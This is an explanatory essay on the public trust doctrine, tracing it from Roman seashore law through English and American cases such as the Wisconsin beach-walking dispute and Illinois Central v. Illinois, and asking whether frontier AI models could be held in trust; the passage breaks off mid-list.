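# The public trust doctrine and whether it could cover advanced AI

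## What it means for a state to hold something in trust

The public trust doctrine is a legal rule under which a state holds certain resources for the public and has only limited freedom to sell them, give them away or neglect them. It has roots in Roman law on the sea and seashore. American courts apply it mainly to navigable water and the land beneath it, and some states have extended it to parks, wildlife and air. Extending it to advanced artificial intelligence is a proposal, not existing law, and is hard to judge without knowing what such a trust consists of. A small Wisconsin case shows most of the elements of a public trust.

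### A walk along Lake Michigan

In the summer of 2025, Paul Florsheim, a professor in Milwaukee, walked past the end of the public beach in the village of Shorewood and continued along the Lake Michigan shore. He had used that stretch for more than fifty years, according to the Center for Water Policy at his university. A homeowner waved him down and asked whether he had seen the no-trespassing sign. Florsheim told Wisconsin Public Radio that he had seen it and chosen to ignore it. The village police gave him a $313 citation.

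Florsheim had kept to the strip between the water's edge and the ordinary high-water mark, the line up to which water is present constantly enough to leave a visible trace, for instance by causing erosion or killing land plants. Nobody disputed where he had walked, only whose strip it was. *Lake Michigan shoreline advocate Paul Florsheim wins in appeals court* (Bence, 2026) reports the village's view that shoreline owners hold everything down to the water. The village had support from *Doemel v. Jantz*, a 1923 case about an inland lake in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court gave the adjoining owner exclusive rights to the strip, so passers-by have to walk in the water. In January 2026 the municipal judge, Margo Kirchner, followed *Doemel* and found Florsheim guilty, but questioned the precedent. "Perhaps the Doemel Court was wrong," she wrote, as quoted in FOX6 News' *Shorewood beach trespassing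 case; man found guilty, plans to appeal*.

On 3 September 2026 Judge J.D. Watts of the Milwaukee County Circuit Court reversed her decision. *Milwaukee County Judge Reverses Trespassing Citation in Lake Michigan Beach Walker Case* (Casey, 2026) reports that he held the strip below the high-water mark to be lakebed, which belongs to the state. He also held that the public trust doctrine protects walking there as a recreational activity, and that Florsheim's walk infringed no shoreline owner's rights. As a county judge, Watts could not overrule *Doemel*, but he held that it offered little guidance here. A memo he had sent the parties in April, Milwaukee County Circuit Court's *Discussion Regarding Parties’ Briefs for Circuit Court Review* (2026), makes his reasons clearer. *Doemel* was a dispute between two private citizens, whereas in Florsheim's case a village was enforcing an ordinance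 against entering the "land of another", and no shoreline owner had come to court to assert a right. Watts suggested that the parties argue about whether the village had authority to regulate the strip at all.

The ruling addresses both who owns the lakebed and who may use it, which are separate questions. State ownership alone would not have helped Florsheim, since a state can fine people who wander into the prisons and vehicle depots it owns. It helped him that the state holds the lakebed for the public, so someone who uses it in a fitting way is not trespassing. The public's right can also exist where the state does not have full title. The memo notes that along navigable streams in Wisconsin, the owner of the bank has a qualified title to the stream bed out to the middle, while the state holds the water in trust. A canoeist can therefore paddle over private ground. Lawyers call the public's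 right to use a resource *jus publicum*, and they call the private title that may exist in the same resource, subject to that right, *jus privatum*.

People litigate over where the public's right to use navigable water ends. The Associated Press (2024) reported on a landowner beside Wisconsin's Rock River who complained that airboats crossed his land whenever the river flooded. State officials had maintained that the public could go anywhere on a navigable waterway as long as they stayed in the water. A Jefferson County judge disagreed and ruled that the public's right ends at the ordinary high-water mark, even during a flood.

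Florsheim's victory is also narrow. Shorewood announced in December 2026 that it would not appeal, so no higher court will take up the case, and a circuit court's decision does not bind the rest of the state. *Doemel* "is still on the books", as the water-law scholar David Strifling said in *Shorewood Won't Appeal Beach Walker's Court Victory* (Casey, 2026). The public may walk below the high-water mark in Indiana and Michigan, but a century after *Doemel*, it remains unsettled whether people may walk on a beach in Wisconsin, even though beaches are among the oldest and most familiar kinds of trust property.

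### From private trusts to public ones

The word "trust" comes from private property law. Suppose a grandmother leaves a block of flats to her son to manage for her granddaughter until the girl turns thirty. The son is the trustee, the granddaughter is the beneficiary, and the flats are the trust property. The son holds legal title and collects the rent, but he may not keep the rent for himself or sell the building cheaply to a friend. He owes the granddaughter fiduciary duties, which means he must be loyal to her interests, honest with her, and careful with the property. If he fails, she can take him to court.

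*The Public Trust Doctrine* (Quirke, 2016), a primer from the University of Oregon's law school, applies this structure to government. Natural resources are the trust property, the government is the trustee, and present and future generations of the public are the beneficiaries. The analogy is inexact in several ways.

The grandmother's will created the family's trust and specifies what it contains, who benefits and when it ends. A public trust usually has no such document. Quirke describes the doctrine as an attribute of sovereignty, meaning that it comes with being a state. By his count, at least five American state constitutions do spell it out, and Wisconsin's declares navigable waters "forever free". Florsheim found that even there the text leaves a good deal open. Elsewhere, judges have had to work out from earlier cases what the trust contains. This is partly why people can seriously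 propose adding things to it, and why their opponents can reply that judges are making the list up.

The trustee is also unusual. A court can replace the son with someone more careful, but it cannot replace the state. One federal court, which Quirke quotes, held in 1981 that the trust "can only be destroyed by the destruction of the sovereign". In America the trustee is normally one of the fifty states. The US Supreme Court remarked in 2012 that the doctrine "remains a matter of state law", a remark that Ruddy (2020), in *Finding a Constitutional Home for the Public Trust Doctrine*, attacks as bad history. Unlike a private trustee, a state writes the laws that govern its own conduct, so much of the enforcement falls to citizens who sue. When the law professor Joseph Sax wrote *The Public Trust Doctrine in Natural Resource Law* (1970), Americans had just begun to bring such suits against the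 agencies that were supposed to protect the public interest, and several dozen started while he was writing. Blumm and Schwartz, in *The Public Trust Doctrine Fifty Years After Sax*, credit his article with resurrecting the doctrine.

English law lets the beneficiaries of a private trust end it early if all of them are competent adults, are together entitled to everything in it, and agree. The beneficiary of a public trust is the public, and if that includes people not yet born, it can never give such agreement. On this view, even if a majority of today's voters wanted to sell a lakebed and spend the money on schools, their consent would not be enough, because they are only some of the people for whom the state holds the lakebed.

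According to Quirke, a government acting as trustee must protect the resource, avoid waste, restore what someone has damaged, refrain from privatising, supervise its agents, act with caution and keep the public informed. He follows the legal scholar Mary Christina Wood in taking these duties from private trust law, and he wrote the primer partly to help citizens hold governments to them. His list is therefore partly an argument about what governments ought to owe, and courts may not enforce all of it everywhere.

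### Selling, regulating and leaving alone

Alienation is the transfer of ownership or lasting control to someone else, by sale, gift or irrevocable grant. Deeding a harbour bed to someone is alienation, but giving them a permit to moor a boat there for the summer is not, since the state gets the mooring back in the autumn.

Private trustees often sell trust property. Unless the will forbids it, a son who holds flats in trust may sell them at a good price and put the money into bonds, because he mostly has to protect their value. A public trustee has to protect the resource itself, which sets a public trust apart from the other relationships a state can have with a resource.

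| The state's position | Example | Can the state sell? | What the public can insist on |
|---|---|---|---|
| It owns the resource as a landlord would | An office building | Yes, under ordinary rules for disposing of state property | That officials follow those rules |
| It regulates a resource that others own | A privately owned wetland | It has nothing to sell | That officials apply the law for as long as the law stands |
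| It holds the resource in trust | The bed of Lake Michigan | No, or only within narrow limits | Use of the resource, and a trustee who looks after it |
| It leaves the resource unowned | Fish in the open ocean | It has nothing to sell | Very little, though anyone may help themselves |

People most easily confuse regulation with trusteeship, since both can produce the same rule. A Wisconsin case shows the difference. The state's Department of Natural Resources had to set the water level of Lake Koshkonong, and the level affected adjacent wetlands. In 2013 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that the department could consider damage to non-navigable wetlands above the high-water mark only under powers granted by statute, not under the public trust doctrine. *Rock-Koshkonong Lake District and the Surprising Narrowing of Wisconsin's Public Trust Doctrine* (Eickelberg, 2026) describes the decision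 as a retreat.

The distinction between a trust and regulation matters even though the department could consider the wetlands under either, because a legislature can remove a statute's protection by repealing it. Regulation rests on what American lawyers call the police power, a state's general power to make laws for health, safety and welfare, which the state is generally free to use or not. A trust imposes a duty on the state that remains in force even if the legislature loses interest.

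The difference also matters to private owners. When a government in the United States seizes private property, or regulates it so heavily that the effect is the same, the law calls this a taking and the government owes compensation. Ruddy, drawing on the legal scholar Richard Lazarus, reasons that regulation which serves the trust can never be a taking of trust property, because the owner's title was subject to the public's right from the start. If that is correct, owners can miss out on a great deal of compensation when their property counts as trust property, and those who learn that it does only after buying it will feel that the state has changed the terms.

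### Three limits on the trustee

Writers on the doctrine usually list three limits on what a state may do with trust property, and most of them, including Ruddy, take the list from Sax.

The property must serve a public purpose and stay open to the public. A fenced police dock on the lake would meet the first requirement but not the second, because the public couldn't fish from it.

The state may not sell trust property, even at a fair price. A fair price would leave the treasury no poorer, so the rule must do more than prevent bad bargains. Sources differ on how absolute it is. An encyclopedia entry, *Public Trust*, lists "not selling the trust property" as a flat restriction. Ruddy is more careful, writing that trust duties can limit a transfer or prohibit it entirely, even when the recipient is a smaller unit of government. When a transfer goes through, the buyer takes the property with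 the public's right still attached. The best-known prohibition dates from 1892, when the US Supreme Court held that Illinois could not convey a large part of the lakebed at Chicago to a railroad.

The state must keep the property for particular kinds of use, either traditional ones or ones that suit the nature of the resource. In Sax's example, San Francisco Bay could be used for a dock or a marina, but it could not be filled for a housing project or a rubbish dump. This limit can rule out projects that satisfy the other two. A city dump is useful to everyone, and a city could build one in the bay without selling any property, but the filled area could no longer be used as part of the bay.

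Judges vary in how strictly they enforce these limits. Ruddy finds that some read a grant of trust property as narrowly as its wording allows, so a vague statute transfers little. Others make the government justify any step that replaces a broad public use with a narrower one, and some forbid the harmful act outright. The first two approaches leave the decision with the legislature but require it to be explicit and to have reasons.

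### The question about AI

Asking whether the public trust doctrine could cover AI requires three terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time; private companies build and own most of them. Model weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so copying the weights amounts to copying the model. An AI capability is something an AI system can do, such as finding flaws in encryption. A capability is distinct from the model that has it and the company that built the model, because two companies may each train a model with the same capability, and deleting one model would leave the capability in the other.

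Wisconsin law can be used to argue both for and against treating any of these as a good that a state must hold in trust. The obvious objection is that no state has ever owned a frontier model, whereas Watts started from the finding that Wisconsin owned the lakebed. The stream beds weaken that objection, because they are privately owned but still subject to a public right. Supporters can also point out that, according to Ruddy, states have extended the doctrine to historical landmarks and even downtown areas. Opponents can cite Lake Koshkonong, in which Wisconsin's highest court declined to extend the trust to adjacent wetlands.

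## The Roman seashore and its passage into English and American law

American lawyers often trace the public's right to a shore back to the *Institutes*, a textbook for first-year law students that the Roman emperor Justinian issued in 533. In Scott's (1932) translation, *Justinian's Institutes*, the first title of book 2 begins by listing things that belong to everyone by natural law: air, running water, the sea and, because of the sea, its shores. Anyone may go down to the shore if he does no damage to the buildings there. The shore extends to the highest tide of winter, which is farther inland than the ordinary high-water mark that Florsheim had to stay below.

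Justinian's compilers copied the list from Marcian, a jurist (a legal expert whose opinions carried authority) who had written his own textbook about three centuries earlier. Marcian's version survives in the *Digest*, a much larger collection of extracts from the jurists, which Justinian issued in the same year for advanced students. Ruhl and McGinn (2020), in *The Roman Public Trust Doctrine*, complain that modern lawyers quote the sentence from the *Institutes* and seldom open the *Digest*. These lawyers miss the *Digest*'s rules on who could build a house on the beach and who could stop him.

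### Common, public and ownerless things

*Res communes* were things common to all people by nature, such as the sea. *Res publicae* were public things that belonged to the Roman people, such as a harbour. *Res nullius* were ownerless things that became the property of the first person to take them, such as a wild fish. A fisherman who sailed from a public harbour and fished in the common sea therefore owned the fish he caught.

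Dursi (2024), in a chapter of *Common (and Collective) Property*, explains that in Roman law anything found in a common thing was ownerless, so fish in the sea, birds in the air and gems on the beach belonged to whoever took them. A fish in a private pond belonged to the pond's owner. Calling the sea common therefore guaranteed access to it but did not limit anyone's catch.

Dursi also argues that Marcian's list was complete. When Marcian named the property of cities, he wrote "theatres, stadiums and similar things", but he added no such phrase to the four common things. Ruhl and McGinn agree that the list was closed, but they think Marcian had just added running water to it. In their view, the jurist Ulpian had set out the category a few years earlier with only the sea, its shores and the air.

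Roman jurists did not agree on how to classify the shore. Celsus, writing in the early second century, held that shores under Roman rule belonged to the Roman people. Marcian put them among the common things. Justinian's compilers did too, but wrote a few lines later that the shores belong to no one. Theodor Mommsen, the nineteenth-century historian of Rome, complained that the category of common things was incoherent.

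### Building on the beach

By the first century BC, rich Romans were lining the coast of central Italy and the Bay of Naples with villas. *The Roman Origins of the Public Trust Doctrine* (Frier, 2019) traces the doctrine to the jurists' efforts to regulate the villas. Extracts from the article in the blog post *The Roman public trust doctrine* (2019) describe how builders used hydraulic concrete, a recent discovery, to extend foundations into the sea. Some villas had fishponds so large that the owners must have been selling to local markets. Hakai Magazine reports that wealthy fish farmers competed with local fishers for the best spots on the coast.

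Roman law started from a rule that would have favoured a senator who wanted to build a villa on a beach where local men dried their nets. According to Neratius, an early second-century jurist, whatever anyone built on the shore became his, much as a fish belongs to the person who catches it. Dursi notes that anyone permitted to build on ordinary public land had to pay the treasury, but a builder on the shore owed no rent because nobody owned the ground.

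The jurists disagreed about whether a person needed permission to build on the shore. Pomponius, writing in the second century, said that the builder should get a decree from the praetor, the magistrate in charge of civil justice. Ulpian discussed the same situation without mentioning a decree. He wrote that others had no right to stop the building and could only demand security against damage to their own property. Frier reads the evidence as showing that the jurists first treated the shore as public property, where building required permission, and later reinforced this with the idea that the shore was common to all.

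An objector who could show harm was in a stronger position. Ulpian allowed anyone who would be harmed by foundations built in the sea to seek an interdict, a magistrate's order forbidding the work. Celsus would not allow piles that made the shore or the sea worse for other users. Pomponius even let people use force to stop a builder who inconvenienced others. The rule for other public places was broader, since any citizen could serve notice on a person who started building there. The jurist Paul explained that the state benefits when as many people as possible can defend its property. That reasoning would have suited Sax's readers, but they were suing their own agencies in the 1970s, while the Roman citizen was acting against another private person.

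The owner of a seaside villa might try to chase fishermen away from the water in front of it. Ulpian held such an owner liable for *iniuria*, an affront to the person, just as if he had kept someone out of the public baths. Ulpian wrote that owners had been claiming a right to exclude without any legal basis, and that emperors had repeatedly ruled against them. One emperor, Antoninus Pius, told the fishermen of Formiae, a coastal town between Rome and Naples, that they could come to the shore to fish as long as they kept away from the buildings.

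If the senator's villa fell down and the site went back to looking like a shore, Neratius held that the ground became public again, as if nobody had ever built on it. Marcian compared this to the rule that gave a Roman prisoner of war his old legal status when he came home. The next person to build there would own the new building. The senator's family could not object that it had held the spot for generations, because Papinian, another leading jurist, ruled that long possession gave nobody title to such places.

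Dursi concludes that people who built on the shore possessed the ground but did not own it, because the jurists avoided the technical term for full Roman ownership when they wrote about the shore. But in a passage Dursi cites, Marcian wrote that builders become owners of the soil as well, for as long as the building stands. On either reading the right ended with the building, though a family that built well and maintained the building could keep its part of the beach for a very long time.

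### How old the idea was

In Plautus's comedy *Rudens*, from about 190 BC, a fisherman hauls up a trunk lost in a shipwreck and refuses to give it back. He argues that the sea is common to all and nobody disputes that the fish he catches are his, so the trunk must be his too. The joke depends on the audience knowing the rule about fish and seeing that it doesn't cover trunks. Dursi infers that the category of common things existed in custom long before any jurist wrote about it.

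Frier uses the same play to support a more modest claim. He agrees that the general idea was familiar, but he thinks jurists created the legal category under the Severan emperors, who ruled from 193 to 235. His account fits the evidence better because it explains why earlier jurists tended to call the shore public and later ones called it common. The play's joke about fish is also weak evidence that a legal category including air already existed.

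People who sue governments over climate change today point to the word "air" in Justinian's list. Ruhl and McGinn think Ulpian probably meant the space in which people caught birds. When smoke from a cheese shop in the town of Minturnae bothered the people above it, the jurists treated the matter as a dispute between neighbours. Dursi (2023), in *Le res communes omnium di marciano*, reports that the word is missing from the oldest manuscripts of the version of the *Digest* that medieval scholars used at Bologna. He also warns that the Roman category and the modern Italian idea of "common goods" are similar but not equivalent.

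### What Rome lacked

None of the Roman passages in this debate makes the state a trustee. Ruhl and McGinn found no evidence that a citizen could sue the Roman authorities over how they managed common things. Frier acknowledges that the jurists imposed no positive duty on the state to protect common things from private appropriation, though he thinks such a duty was arguably implicit in the category.

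The modern trust fits poorly with Roman ideas about ownership, because it gives the trustee and the beneficiary different rights in the same property. *What Roman Antiquity Had to Offer* quotes Buckland and McNair's comparison of Roman and English law, in which they explain that the classical jurists did not divide ownership in this way. Several people could own a thing together, but a landlord remained the full owner of his property and his tenant had only the landlord's promise. A Roman could oblige his heir to pass property on to someone else, but this was part of the law of wills.

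None of these passages forbids an emperor to give a beach away, and several suggest that the authorities could grant substantial rights. Ulpian mentioned people who had leased fishing rights from the state and could go to court to protect them. Paul considered what should happen if someone had a private right in the sea itself. Ulpian also discussed a man who had the emperor's general permission to build in a public place. He wrote that the man could not use it to inconvenience others unless the emperor had expressly said so. Some American judges read grants of trust property just as narrowly, but that rule still lets a ruler give the property away if he does so expressly.

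Frier nevertheless describes the result as "a sort of equitable trust", in which the state owned property for the benefit of all its citizens. His best evidence is the rule about fallen buildings. He reasons that because the ground always reverted when a building fell, the state could permanently transfer ordinary public property but not the shore. This inference is open to doubt because the rule applied to people who had simply built there. It is uncertain whether it would also have ended the rights of someone with an express imperial grant.

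Ruhl and McGinn trace the limit on sale to the Roman rules for public property, which jurists divided into two kinds. The state could treat property that produced income much as a private owner would, but it could not alienate property meant for public use, such as theatres and baths. They argue that Ulpian based the category of common things on the rules for this second kind, including the limit on alienation. Ulpian did compare the fisherman to a bather, but he was deciding whether the fisherman could sue for an affront and did not address the sale of beaches.

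If they are right, the Roman rule against sale began with things people had built. That would support extending a trust beyond natural resources, for example to an AI model. But Roman theatres and baths were already public property when the rule applied to them, whereas a model trained by a private company is not.

Ruhl and McGinn find solid Roman support for the traditional American doctrine, meaning public use of the water and the shore and limits on their alienation. They find none for the duties that Sax and his successors added, such as a duty to regulate private polluters that citizens can enforce in court. Their first conclusion seems a little generous, because the texts support public use much better than the limit on alienation, the feature that makes the American doctrine unusual.

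### Bracton, the fish weirs and Hale

Scholars in western Europe rediscovered the *Digest* in the eleventh century, and lawyers soon put its rules about the shore to uses far beyond what the Roman jurists had in mind. Venetian lawyers argued that Venice answered to neither pope nor emperor because the city stood on piles in the sea, and whatever people build in the sea belongs to the builders. In 1609 the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius used the category of common things to argue that Portugal and Spain could not own the sea routes to the Indies.

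A thirteenth-century treatise on English law and custom, attributed to the judge Henry de Bracton, repeats the Roman list of common things almost word for word and includes the public's right to fish in rivers and harbours. This may not have been English law at the time. English kings had been granting fisheries and stretches of shore to lords and monasteries for generations, which is hard to reconcile with a shore that belonged to everyone.

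In Magna Carta, in 1215, King John agreed to remove all fish weirs from the Thames, the Medway and the rest of England, except on the sea coast. Weirs were barriers of stakes or nets that trapped fish and obstructed boats. Later lawyers treated the clause as a guarantee of public fishing, but it was more likely meant to keep rivers open to boats. The exception for the coast also makes it a poor authority for rights in the seashore. Still, the king had promised to limit what could be done in public waters, and the Roman texts contained no similar promise.

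Sir Matthew Hale, a leading English judge of the seventeenth century, wrote the account that American lawyers relied on most. His treatise on the sea and its shores, *De Jure Maris*, was not printed until 1787. According to Hale, the king owned the shore and the bed of tidal waters unless someone could show otherwise. A subject could acquire them by royal grant or long use. He then held the *jus privatum*, the private title, but could not use it to damage the *jus publicum*, which protected such things as passage by boat.

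Hale's scheme allowed a division that the Roman jurists had avoided, since one person could own the mud while everyone else kept the right to sail over it. It was also more favorable to private owners than Roman law had been, because Hale accepted that long possession could give title to the shore, which Papinian had denied. English law thus gave the public a clearer right in land that the king had granted away, but it did not stop him from granting it.

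### Oysters in New Jersey

American courts were citing Roman law before independence. In *Harrison v. Sterett*, a Maryland case of 1774, Thomas Harrison complained that his neighbour had blocked his boats by dumping sand and stones in the Patapsco River. The court cited the *Institutes* for the principle that river banks and the seashore are public. This principle counted against Harrison, because the court treated the obstruction of a public river as a wrong against the public at large, and he had not proved the special injury that a private person needed to sue over it. Lawyers would now call this a problem of standing, the right of a particular person to bring a claim.

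Later courts usually treat *Arnold v. Mundy*, which the New Jersey Supreme Court decided in 1821, as the beginning of the American doctrine. Arnold had staked out and planted an oyster bed in tidal water beside his farm. Mundy took oysters from it, and Arnold sued him for trespass. Arnold traced his title to seventeenth-century grants from Charles II, so the court had to decide whether the king could give away land under tidal water.

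Chief Justice Andrew Kirkpatrick ruled against Arnold, so the oysters remained open to everyone. In his view, the king had held tidal waters for the common use of his subjects and had passed them to the rulers of the colony on the same terms. At the Revolution, the people of New Jersey took the king's place. Their legislature could regulate fishing, build docks and improve the oyster beds, but it could not make an absolute grant that deprived all citizens of their common right.

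Kirkpatrick went further than either Hale or the Maryland court, because he limited what the government could do. He cited Bracton, "quoting from Justinian", in support. Ruhl and McGinn point out that the passage he used concerns fishing in rivers and harbours, which were public things, and that he did not cite the famous list of common things. To justify limiting the legislature, he appealed to the law of nature and to what a free people would tolerate.

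Courts then stopped using Roman law in the most important cases. In *Martin v. Waddell* (1842) the US Supreme Court also ruled against a private claim to New Jersey oyster beds that rested on Charles II's grants. Ruhl and McGinn observe that courts used no Roman law in this decision, in the others usually credited with leading to the Chicago harbour case of 1892, or in the Chicago case itself.

### Whether the pedigree matters

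The law professor James Huffman has attacked the Roman story as bad history. According to Ruhl and McGinn, he argues that Roman law guaranteed no inalienable right to the shore, that the common things were common mostly because they were plentiful and little in demand, and that until late in the empire the Romans did not distinguish the state from the person of its ruler. Huffman relied heavily on a 1976 article by Patrick Deveney, who wrote that Roman law was "innocent of the idea of trusts" and let private monopolies exploit everything on the coast worth having.

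The second objection fits the evidence badly, since emperors would hardly have kept ruling on who could fish in front of a villa if nobody had been competing for the space. Ruhl and McGinn also accuse Huffman's sources of ignoring the property that the state kept for public use, and of quoting jurists without regard to when they wrote. To the objection that Rome had no trust in the modern sense, they reply that American law has English roots even though the United States never had a king. That reply supports a claim of Roman descent, but some American lawyers go further and claim an "unbroken line" from Justinian to the present. Ruhl and McGinn deliberately leave the English part of that line unexamined. Hale makes the stronger claim harder to defend, because he allowed private ownership of the shore.

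Others would defend the doctrine without relying on its history. The law professor Hope Babcock calls the Roman story a useful fiction that should be left in place even if it is wrong. In a book published soon after his 1970 article, Sax traced the doctrine to the Roman Empire, but in 1980 he wrote that neither Roman law nor the English experience with tidal land was the place to look for its core. The origins of a rule against selling a harbour do not determine whether the rule is wise. Kirkpatrick's argument about what a legislature owes its citizens likewise does not depend on Justinian's textbook.

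The age of the rule does matter for compensation. Ruddy argues that regulation serving the trust is never a taking, but this works only if the public's right is older than the owner's title. The right need not date back to Rome. Someone who bought a New Jersey oyster bed in 1850 could have learned of the public's right from *Arnold v. Mundy*. The owner of something that a court adds to the trust today had no such warning, and is unlikely to accept that Marcian's text provided one.

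## The Chicago harbour grant and Illinois Central Railroad v. Illinois

In April 1869 the Illinois legislature granted a railroad company more than 1,000 acres of the bed of Lake Michigan, just off Chicago. Four years later it repealed the grant. States normally cannot do this, because the US Constitution forbids them to pass laws "impairing the obligation of contracts", and the US Supreme Court had protected completed grants of state land under that clause since 1810. But in *Illinois Central Railroad Company v. Illinois* (1892) the Court upheld the repeal by four votes to three. The majority reasoned that Illinois held the lakebed in trust and so could not give the railroad a lasting right to it.

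Supporters and critics of the public trust doctrine agree that *Illinois Central* is its leading American case, though it broke with most earlier law. Kearney and Merrill (2004), in *The Origins of the American Public Trust Doctrine*, explain that a government could generally sell land under navigable water, and that the buyer took it subject to the public's right to sail and fish there, which was roughly Hale's scheme. Chief Justice Kirkpatrick had gone further in *Arnold v. Mundy*, but the justices who relied on his ruling in 1892 may not have known that New Jersey's courts had since effectively repudiated it.

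### The grant

In the 1860s ships at Chicago loaded and unloaded in the Chicago River, which was so narrow and congested that many people wanted an outer harbour in the lake. The Illinois Central Railroad already ran along the waterfront. In the early 1850s the lake was washing away the city's lakeside park and threatening the expensive houses behind it, but residents could not agree on who should pay for a breakwater. The railroad offered to build one if the city let it enter along the shore. By then so much of the park had gone that part of the line ran on trestles in the water.

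Ownership of the lakebed was uncertain. As American lawyers understood English law, the king owned the bed of tidal water, while the bed of any other river or lake belonged to whoever owned the banks. Lake Michigan has almost no tide, so by that rule its bed belonged to the owners of the shore. When Senator Stephen Douglas let the railroad cross his lakeside land in 1852, he reserved in the deed everything out to the centre of the lake. By the late 1860s courts were moving towards the view that states owned the beds of all waters that ships could use. On that view, the site of the future harbour belonged to Illinois, and a company that wanted it had to persuade the legislature.

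The act of 16 April 1869 gave the Illinois Central the state's whole title to the lakebed for a mile east of the company's tracks and breakwater. The company could hold the land for ever but not sell it. It had to pay the state 7 per cent of its gross receipts from the land, the same share it already owed on its other business. It could not obstruct the harbour or impair navigation, and the legislature could regulate what it charged ships to dock.

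The act also required the Illinois Central and two other railroads to pay the city $800,000 for part of the lakeside park, where they wanted to build a new station. Kearney and Merrill show that this sum covered only the park, although some writers have taken it for the price of the harbour. The state was therefore to receive a share of future income for the lakebed and nothing in advance.

The governor vetoed the act, but the legislature overrode him by 52 votes to 30 in the House and 14 to 11 in the Senate. The Illinois constitution then required only a simple majority to override a veto.

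### The repeal and the lawsuit

In July 1869 the railroads gave Chicago's comptroller, Walter Kimball, a first instalment of $200,000, but the city council resolved the next year not to accept it unless the courts forced it to. According to the US Supreme Court's statement of the facts, Kimball left office with the money still in a bank account in his own name, and returned it to the railroads in 1874 or later. The Illinois Central formally accepted the grant of the lakebed in 1870. The legislature repealed the act on 15 April 1873, during the populist agitation known as the Granger Movement.

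The company went on building piers, and in 1883 the state's attorney general sued to establish who owned what. The case moved to a federal court, where Justice John Harlan of the Supreme Court heard it as a circuit judge. He avoided the hardest question by reading the 1869 act as a mere revocable licence to improve the harbour on the state's behalf. He noted that the company had paid nothing for its new powers and that the act did not require it to build anything.

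All sides appealed. *United States Reports, Volume 146* lists nine justices on the Supreme Court, but Samuel Blatchford and Chief Justice Melville Fuller did not take part. Blatchford owned shares in the railroad, and Fuller had represented the city earlier in the case. George Shiras dissented, joined by Horace Gray and Henry Brown. The majority was Stephen Field, Lucius Lamar, David Brewer and Harlan, who was voting on an appeal from his own decision.

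The railroad lost the open lakebed but could go on using its tracks and breakwater. It could also keep the land it had filled in front of its own lakeside lots, along with the piers there, provided that they stopped where the water became deep enough for ships. Owners of shoreland had a right to build out that far, subject to regulation. The Court told the lower court to find out whether the company had built further.

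### Field's reasoning

Field, writing for the majority, first had to show that Illinois owned the lakebed. He argued that English courts had used the tide as the test for public ownership because nearly all navigable water in England is tidal. Public ownership was meant to keep private owners from interfering with shipping, and that reason applied equally to the Great Lakes. Illinois had therefore owned its part of the bed of Lake Michigan since it became a state in 1818.

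Field then distinguished a state's title to the bed of navigable water from the United States' title to public land that it meant to sell to settlers. The state's was "a title held in trust for the people of the state", so that they could sail, trade and fish without interference from private parties. He cited a recent case in which another judge had compared New Jersey's submerged land with its statehouse in Trenton. The state owned both, but it held only the submerged land for the public's use.

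Field accepted that, under the trust, a state could still grant parcels of the lakebed to people who would build the wharves and docks that ships need. He said that the earlier decisions upholding grants had mostly concerned such parcels. In some of those decisions, judges had described a state's ownership as absolute, but Field thought this language should be read in light of the facts that had prompted it. He distinguished these grants from giving up the bed of an entire harbour, because the state would then also give up its general control of the harbour.

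Field went through what the act allowed to show how much control was at stake. The railroad could put off harbour improvements indefinitely, or build as many docks as it liked, wherever it liked, and rent them out on its own terms. The ban on selling the land meant little when the company could lease it for any period and renew the lease at will, and the ban on obstructing navigation added nothing to existing law. The grant covered more than three times the area of the existing outer harbour and was as large as all the merchandise docks along the Thames in London. Ships arrived at or left Chicago 22,096 times in the year to June 1886.

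Field also imagined the legislature handing the harbour to a foreign country. He wrote that everyone would call that a gross breach of trust, and that all the same objections applied to a private corporation. This comparison goes too far, because Illinois had chartered the railroad and could still tax, regulate and sue it more freely than it could a foreign government.

Justice Field then wrote that a state could no more abdicate its trust over navigable waters than its police power, the comparison that later courts have quoted most. A state might delegate some of its police power to a city for a time, but it could always take it back. No legislature could bind later ones to leave a harbour in private hands, since the rules a harbour needs may change from one day to the next.

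If that is right, the repeal broke no contract, because the Constitution did not bind later legislatures to a grant of trust property that disregarded the trust. The railroad had held the lakebed only as long as the state allowed. Field admitted that he could cite no case in which a court had struck down such a grant, but he believed that nobody had ever before let a private corporation take control of a great city's harbour.

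Field left open whether a grant of all the land under a state's navigable waters is void or only revocable, a question that has troubled lawyers since. He wrote that such a grant would be held, "if not absolutely void on its face, as subject to revocation". A citizen could in principle ask a court to set aside a void grant even while the legislature stands by it, but if the grant is only revocable, the public has to wait for a legislature that wants the land back. Illinois had already repealed its grant, so Field did not need to choose. He also remarked that a state resuming its trust might owe the company something for improvements made in the meantime, but he did not say how much or on what basis.

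### The Mississippi lottery

The comparison with the police power came from a case about gambling. In 1867 the Mississippi legislature granted a twenty-five-year charter to the Mississippi Agricultural and Manufacturing Aid Society, which ran a lottery. In return the company paid $5,000 for the benefit of the state university and promised $1,000 a year plus half of one per cent of its ticket receipts. In 1868 a convention drafted a new state constitution that banned all lotteries, including those already authorised, and voters ratified it the following year. The company kept selling tickets. When the state took it to court in 1874, both sides agreed that it had done everything its charter required.

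The railroad had a respectable argument. Oxford University Press's *Louisiana State Lottery Co. v. Fitzpatrick* describes a federal case from about the same time in which Louisiana had tried to repeal a lottery company's charter. Judge Edward Billings ruled that a state could not take away a corporation's vested rights, even if most people had come to see its business as immoral.

In *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880) the Supreme Court unanimously took the opposite view. Chief Justice Morrison Waite accepted that the Constitution protected contracts in corporate charters, but he held that the lottery company's charter contained no such contract, because the legislature had no power to make one. He called the power to govern "a trust committed by the people" and held that a state could not give any of it away. Legislators could decide matters of public health and morals while they held office,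 but they could not sell their successors' power to do the same. The company had only a licence, which the state could withdraw even if the company had paid for it.

Twelve years later, Field repeated almost exactly what Waite had said about selling the discretion of later legislatures, but did not name the case. He cited *Newton v. Commissioners* instead. There, the Ohio legislature had promised to keep a county seat permanently in one town, and a later legislature moved it. The Court held that no legislature could make a binding contract on such a subject.

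A lakebed fits this reasoning less easily than a lottery does. Waite distinguished property rights, which the Constitution's contract clause protects, from governmental rights, which it does not. He conceded that the two were not always easy to tell apart. Permission to run a lottery is plainly governmental, since the state could ban lotteries, but land is an ordinary kind of property. Field's argument therefore works only if owning the bed of a harbour is part of governing the harbour. He thought it was, because whoever owns the bed and builds on it will control the water above.

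The comparison is also inexact. A state cannot permanently give away even a small part of its police power, but Field allowed it to give away small parts of a lakebed, so he needed a rule for deciding which parts.

### A pier, a marina and a whole harbour

Field's rule is that the state can never lose control of trust land, with two exceptions:

- parcels "used in promoting the interests of the public therein"; and
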